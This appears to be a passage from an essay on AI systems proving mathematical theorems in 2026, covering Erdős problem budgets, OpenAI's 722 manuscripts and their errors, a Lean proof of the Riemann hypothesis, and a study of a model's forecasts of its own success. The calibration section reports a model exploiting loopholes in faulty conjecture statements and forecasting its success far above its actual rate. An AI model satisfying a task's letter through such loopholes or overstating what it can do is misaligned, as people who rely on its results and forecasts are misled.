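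The first disproof of this conjecture shows how a result can depend on the budget. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so they metered its spending at the prices of a cheaper model. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran on to about $550. One of them disproved problem 1 at a cost of $405, so it would have failed if it had stopped at $300. Adamczewski and Bloom do not count this disproof in the official score.

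The official run cost roughly $20,000 and solved 2 problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much, and solved 5, although some of the money was spent solving the same problems again.

Whether Astra solves a problem depends on chance as well as budget. It solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. If its chance of solving a problem is one in three, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time, so it may also have been able to solve a few of the 63 unsolved problems. It probably could not have solved most of them, since another 172 attempts on 56 of them all failed. Budget works like the step limit n in Bjerring and Skipper's theory, except that it changes the odds of finding a proof and does not set a sharp boundary.

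An internal OpenAI system has worked with a far larger budget. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question about 90 years old. According to The Next Web, roughly 10,000 copies of the system worked on it for about 88 hours, at a cost OpenAI puts in the millions of dollars. Because Astra is a different system, this result doesn't show that it would have succeeded with the same money.

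A model could also fail the Erdős test after finding a correct argument, because it has to write the argument in Lean and prove any known theorem it uses that Lean's library lacks. An OpenAI model's proof settling another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

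If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried, but families and problems may not match one to one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also describes the manuscripts as the results that OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved many less significant problems as well.

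About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the others by reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

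The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Those proofs would have an invalid step, like the proofs that other models wrote for false research statements, and fluent writing can make such a step hard to notice.

The manuscript that experts have examined most closely concerns the *zeta function*, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model produced a claimed proof of a weaker result, that none of them has a real part above 7/8, and a second manuscript gave a separate argument for the bound 11/12. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*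 (2026) that a person would have won a Fields Medal for the result.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through a proof of this weaker result by 19 October. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier methods contributed to the work, was more cautious. He said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it (quoted in kwnorton, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*).

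Other results remain hard to judge. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, quoted in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), said he did not know whether anybody understood the proof. As of late November, nobody had verified it.

### Riemann, and what Lean certifies

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. A group of independent mathematicians then confirmed every step with several proof-checkers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. If all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8, so the proof confirms the October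 result without relying on OpenAI's manuscripts. It does not show that OpenAI's arguments for that result are valid.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil published Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had studied the draft for months and had so far judged it favourably. *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026) reports that mathematicians found errors in it within eight hours with the help of AI models. Models can evidently help to check real research, but a single success doesn't show how often they report errors that aren't there.

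A Lean check guarantees only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to confirm that this statement means what the mathematicians intended. In a study described in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

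The same article reports that on 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the difficulty of deduction itself. Roughly, the hypothesis is that any program for testing whether a list of three-part clauses is consistent needs exponential time on the worst inputs. If the disproof is correct, contradictions in the worst such lists are easier to find than most researchers assumed. Finding them could still take far more than polynomial time, so P and NP may well differ.

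### Does a model know what it can prove?

A system that fails to prove some theorems can still be useful if it can predict which ones those are. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026). On 12 August, they asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis (a field that applies calculus to curved shapes), half of them fairly obscure and half moderately well known. The model had to be at least 50% confident of settling each conjecture in one or two sessions, and it gave a probability for each. It then worked on them until 1 September, using web search, mathematical software and parallel copies of itself to review its arguments.

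Khaitan and colleagues later excluded 13 of the 100 problems. Eight had already been solved, including five that the model had wrongly described as open, and five had faulty statements. In two of those five, the model had found a loophole. In one, the statement allowed a number to be zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition.

Of the remaining 87 conjectures, the model settled 9, or 10%. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, which would mean settling about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Answering 10% every time would have scored about 0.093.

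| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model was much better at ranking the problems. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems with a forecast of at least 75% and 5 of the other 70, so a mathematician with a limited budget would have done better to start with the first group.

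The 71% is uncertain because it is based on only nine successes. A standard estimate gives a margin of about 20 percentage points either way, so the model's ranking could be barely better than chance or very good. There were also fewer than nine independent successes, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

The overconfidence is too large to be chance, but the design probably exaggerates it. Even if a model's estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and a list limited to estimates above 50% will include many of those. The model also had to list 100 such problems, even if it would otherwise have listed fewer. Nearly half of its forecasts were between 50% and 59%, as one would expect if it added weaker candidates to reach 100. Forecasts for problems chosen by someone else might be less inflated.

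The model had nearly three weeks for problems it expected to settle in one or two sessions, so lack of time does not explain its failures. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often mistook a plausible first step for a proof. In the problem it rated at 90%, it reduced the conjecture to some inequalities that it could not prove. A logical inductor given the results of many such attempts would learn that only about one in ten succeeds. The model gave all its forecasts before it started, so the study does not show whether it would have learned from its failures.

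All nine solutions have Lean proofs. Lean's library lacks much of geometric analysis, so some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean has not verified. Khaitan and colleagues state these assumptions openly. They regard the counterexamples as their strongest evidence, because Lean checks those without such assumptions and a reader can check them by hand.

### Counting missed theorems

Most of the famous results were reported without a count of failures. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and put the cost of each advance at under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, complained more generally that "successes are announced and failures are not." The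 October release did give a rough total, but Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

When a model fails to settle an open conjecture, nobody can tell whether it missed a consequence of the axioms until someone else proves the conjecture or its negation. Possibly neither follows from the axioms. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's October release. The four models that scored zero had therefore missed all 17 results within their $300 budgets, and Astra had missed 15 in its official run. These counts can only rise as people solve more of the problems.

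It is also often unclear how much of a success is due to the AI system and how much to the person using it. OpenAI says that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model. Alpöge guided Claude through repeated attempts at the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, his expertise played a major role, so his proof shows what a specialist can do with Claude rather than what Claude would prove on its own.

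These results come from different systems. Astra solved the Erdős problems, GPT-5.6 Sol made the forecasts, and an unreleased model wrote the manuscripts. GPT-5.5 was tested on several kinds of task, including ProLong, the false research statements and the Erdős problems, but the models that failed the retold puzzles date from 2025. Researchers would have to give both tasks to the same version of a model, under the same conditions, to find out whether a system that proves new theorems still gets short inferences wrong. Astra had up to three days and a proof-checker for each Erdős problem, while models in the short-inference tests often had to answer immediately.
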